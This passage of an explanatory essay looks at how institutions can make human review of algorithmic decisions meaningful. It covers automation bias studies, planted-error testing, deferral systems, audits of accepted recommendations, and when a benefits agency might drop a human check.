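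On that reading, a high rate of agreement with an excellent system could count against an institution even if its staff check every case. To show that they do, the institution needs a record of what staff concluded independently, at least for a sample of cases.

Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in February that the European Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. In March, the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change.

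### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The rules then make flawed systems look acceptable, and agencies and vendors can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

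The bail judges who made worse decisions when they overrode a risk score support Green's claim. But the call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, so the claim is too strong if it means that reviewers never help. It is much more convincing when applied to a rule that someone must approve every output of a system that usually performs better than they do.

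That reviewer can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency in its drivers. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault, as she was. But a company has less reason to fix its procedures if only the driver is held criminally responsible.

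Gaube and colleagues share the concern about people who have responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they think institutions can design better oversight. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An institution can test whether its oversight meets each of three increasingly demanding standards: the person takes over when the system fails, the person finds the system's errors, and the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

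Green's own alternative also requires evidence. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* says that under it, an institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, then submit it to democratic review. The remaining dispute is mainly over who has to prove what. Requiring the agency to show before launch that its human check works seems right, because a useless check can produce the same signatures as a good one.

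### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers who record their own judgement before they see the recommendation can't simply copy it. In an online experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that force people to think, including this one. These designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than displaying explanations did, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

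In a less encouraging study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

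Judging first therefore lowers accuracy when the system is better than the reviewer and the reviewer has the final word. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first also did better than those who saw it second. An institution can keep most of the benefit by collecting the reviewer's independent judgement and sending disagreements to a third person.

The radiologists in Fogliato's study took no longer when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, but they would have read the X-rays anyway. The benefits reviewer would have to start reading files, and could then handle 80 a day instead of 400.

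### Required reasons

Making people accountable for their decisions can help, depending on what they are accountable for. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have this effect. A hospital that asks its staff to justify only their overrides holds them accountable for disagreeing with the AI rather than for accuracy.

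Requiring the benefits reviewer to write a note giving reasons for every decision would be fairer but slow. At one minute per note, 400 decisions would take six hours and 40 minutes. Notes on 20 overrides and 20 randomly chosen acceptances would take 40 minutes. The reviewer shouldn't know in advance which acceptances will need a note, or they may read only those files carefully.

Requiring written reasons can also make decisions less accurate, because a reviewer may drop a good override that is hard to put into words. A short list of reasons with a box for "other" makes this less likely, as long as managers don't treat "other" as a sign that the override was unjustified.

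### Planted errors

Airport security staff already work with planted errors. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. This measures what Bauer calls an ability that is invisible in the output, and it may also help screeners stay alert.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments suggested that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, could reduce the misses. But people who expect more targets also tend to raise more false alarms.

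If the agency adds eight files with known errors to the 80 that its reviewer reads each day, the extra reading takes 48 minutes a day. After 20 working days, the agency has 160 results. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The share of wrong recommendations in the reviewer's pile also rises from 5% to about 14%, so some additional false overrides are likely. The agency must include extra correct files to measure these overrides and remove every planted file before it affects a claimant.

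Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that were planted, so a reviewer who catches every wrong income figure may still miss a forged letter.

### Giving people the cases where they help

In an approach called learning to defer, a model handles some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, based on an estimate of whether it or the person is more likely to be right. Training the model therefore requires past cases that include the person's answers.

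Suppose the agency's software can separate 80 hard files from 320 easy ones, and 16 of its 20 mistakes are among the hard files. The reviewer, working no longer than before, reads only those 80 and decides 72 of them correctly. That leaves 12 mistakes for the day instead of 20, with eight on the hard files and four on the easy ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with a system called CoDoC on past medical data, so the results affected nobody's treatment. In a British screening programme, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading of mammograms, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The Swedish mammography trial provides better evidence that sorting cases can work in practice. It used a simpler rule, in which cases with high scores got a second reader. Traffic-light warnings on suspect recommendations also direct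 attention to some cases over others, and they improved physicians' scores in the follow-up to the Qazi trial.

However, nobody sees the four mistakes on the easy files, where the software's confidence was high. If a new form causes errors without lowering that confidence, such mistakes could increase unnoticed. The reviewer should therefore still read some easy files at random, even though this leaves less time for the hard ones. A reviewer who sees only hard files all day will also tire sooner.

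### Auditing acceptances as well as overrides

Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied the warnings a computer system gave doctors when they prescribed drugs. The doctors overrode about 78% of the warnings related to kidney function and 77% of those about allergies. But the researchers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have seen little difference between the two groups.

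That study sampled overrides. An audit also has to sample acceptances, where most of the mistakes may be. Suppose the agency's staff override 240 of 8,000 recommendations in a month, and an auditor rereads 100 overrides and 100 acceptances:

| | Cases | Wrong in the sample of 100 | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 240 | 40 | 96 |
| Acceptances | 7,760 | 4 | About 310 |

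If the agency audited only overrides, it would find that 40% were wrong and might tell its staff to override less. But staff make more than three times as many mistakes by accepting recommendations as by overriding them. The estimate of 310 mistaken acceptances is rough, because four mistakes in a sample of 100 would be consistent with anything from about 90 to 770 in the month. The agency could narrow the range by combining samples from several months.

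At six minutes a file, the audit takes 20 hours and doesn't slow any claimant's decision. The auditor should judge each case without seeing the recommendation or what the reviewer did, since auditors can defer too. There is less evidence that showing reviewers their scores makes them better at overriding.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so an audit can't mark them right or wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the supplier's fairness standard of 80%. A reviewer may still consider the selection fair, and European discrimination law doesn't settle the question by that ratio. An audit can still check whether the reviewer noticed the gap and gave a relevant reason for the decision.

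### Practice without the system

Staff can override a system only if they can still do the work themselves. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that staff should also practise working out what is happening, as reviewers have to do. The study was small and had no comparison group that practised more, so it is weak evidence about how much practice is enough.

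If the benefits reviewer works without the software one day in 20 and decides 80 files that day instead of 400, the monthly total falls 4%, from 8,000 to 7,680. Claimants whose files come up that day may get a less accurate decision. The agency can avoid that risk by using old files with known outcomes, though these give less practice in handling a real backlog. The reviewer also gets practice by judging a file before seeing the software's output.

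### When to remove the human check

An institution should consider removing a human check if a fair test shows that the check makes results worse or changes almost nothing, even after a serious attempt to improve it. The system must also predict or decide the right thing, and the people it affects must resemble those in its tests. Institutions should also consider removing a check that comes too late to prevent harm, which is why grid operators don't approve each action of a protective relay. Robodebt met none of these conditions.

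The benefits agency should remove only part of its check. Its reviewer improves the results on the 80 hard files and should keep deciding those. On the 320 easy files, the reviewer signs without reading, which delays the decision and misleads claimants about who made it. If a later version of the software does as well as the reviewer on the hard files too, the agency could use the reviewer's 480 minutes differently. Twenty appeals at 15 minutes each would take 300 minutes, leaving 180 to read 30 random files.

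The reviewer reads 600 random files a month, which lets the agency monitor the software's error rate. The software would now make about 12 mistakes a day, eight on the hard files and four on the easy ones, for an error rate of 3%. About 18 of the 600 files would therefore be wrong, so the agency would soon notice if the rate doubled. But the reviewer catches only about one of the 12 mistakes each day in this sample, and the other 11 will stand unless the claimants appeal.

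The appeal therefore has to be easy to use. Claimants need to know that software made the decision and which facts it used, and their payments should continue while they wait. The person who hears the appeal needs everything that effective oversight requires, including the power to grant the benefit. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR already gives people the right to human intervention and to contest an automated decision that rests on a contract or consent. The CJEU requires the same safeguards in any law that authorises automated decisions.

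The agency also needs a fallback that it has tested on a planned day, with enough trained staff to decide urgent claims without the software. It should set in advance the error rate at which it will switch the software off, because a manager with a growing backlog will be tempted to wait.

Finally, somebody has to be liable for wrong decisions when there is no reviewer to blame. The agency should accept that liability in writing and compensate the people affected, and it can then try to recover the money from the supplier. If neither is willing to bear that cost, they probably don't trust the software enough to let it decide alone.
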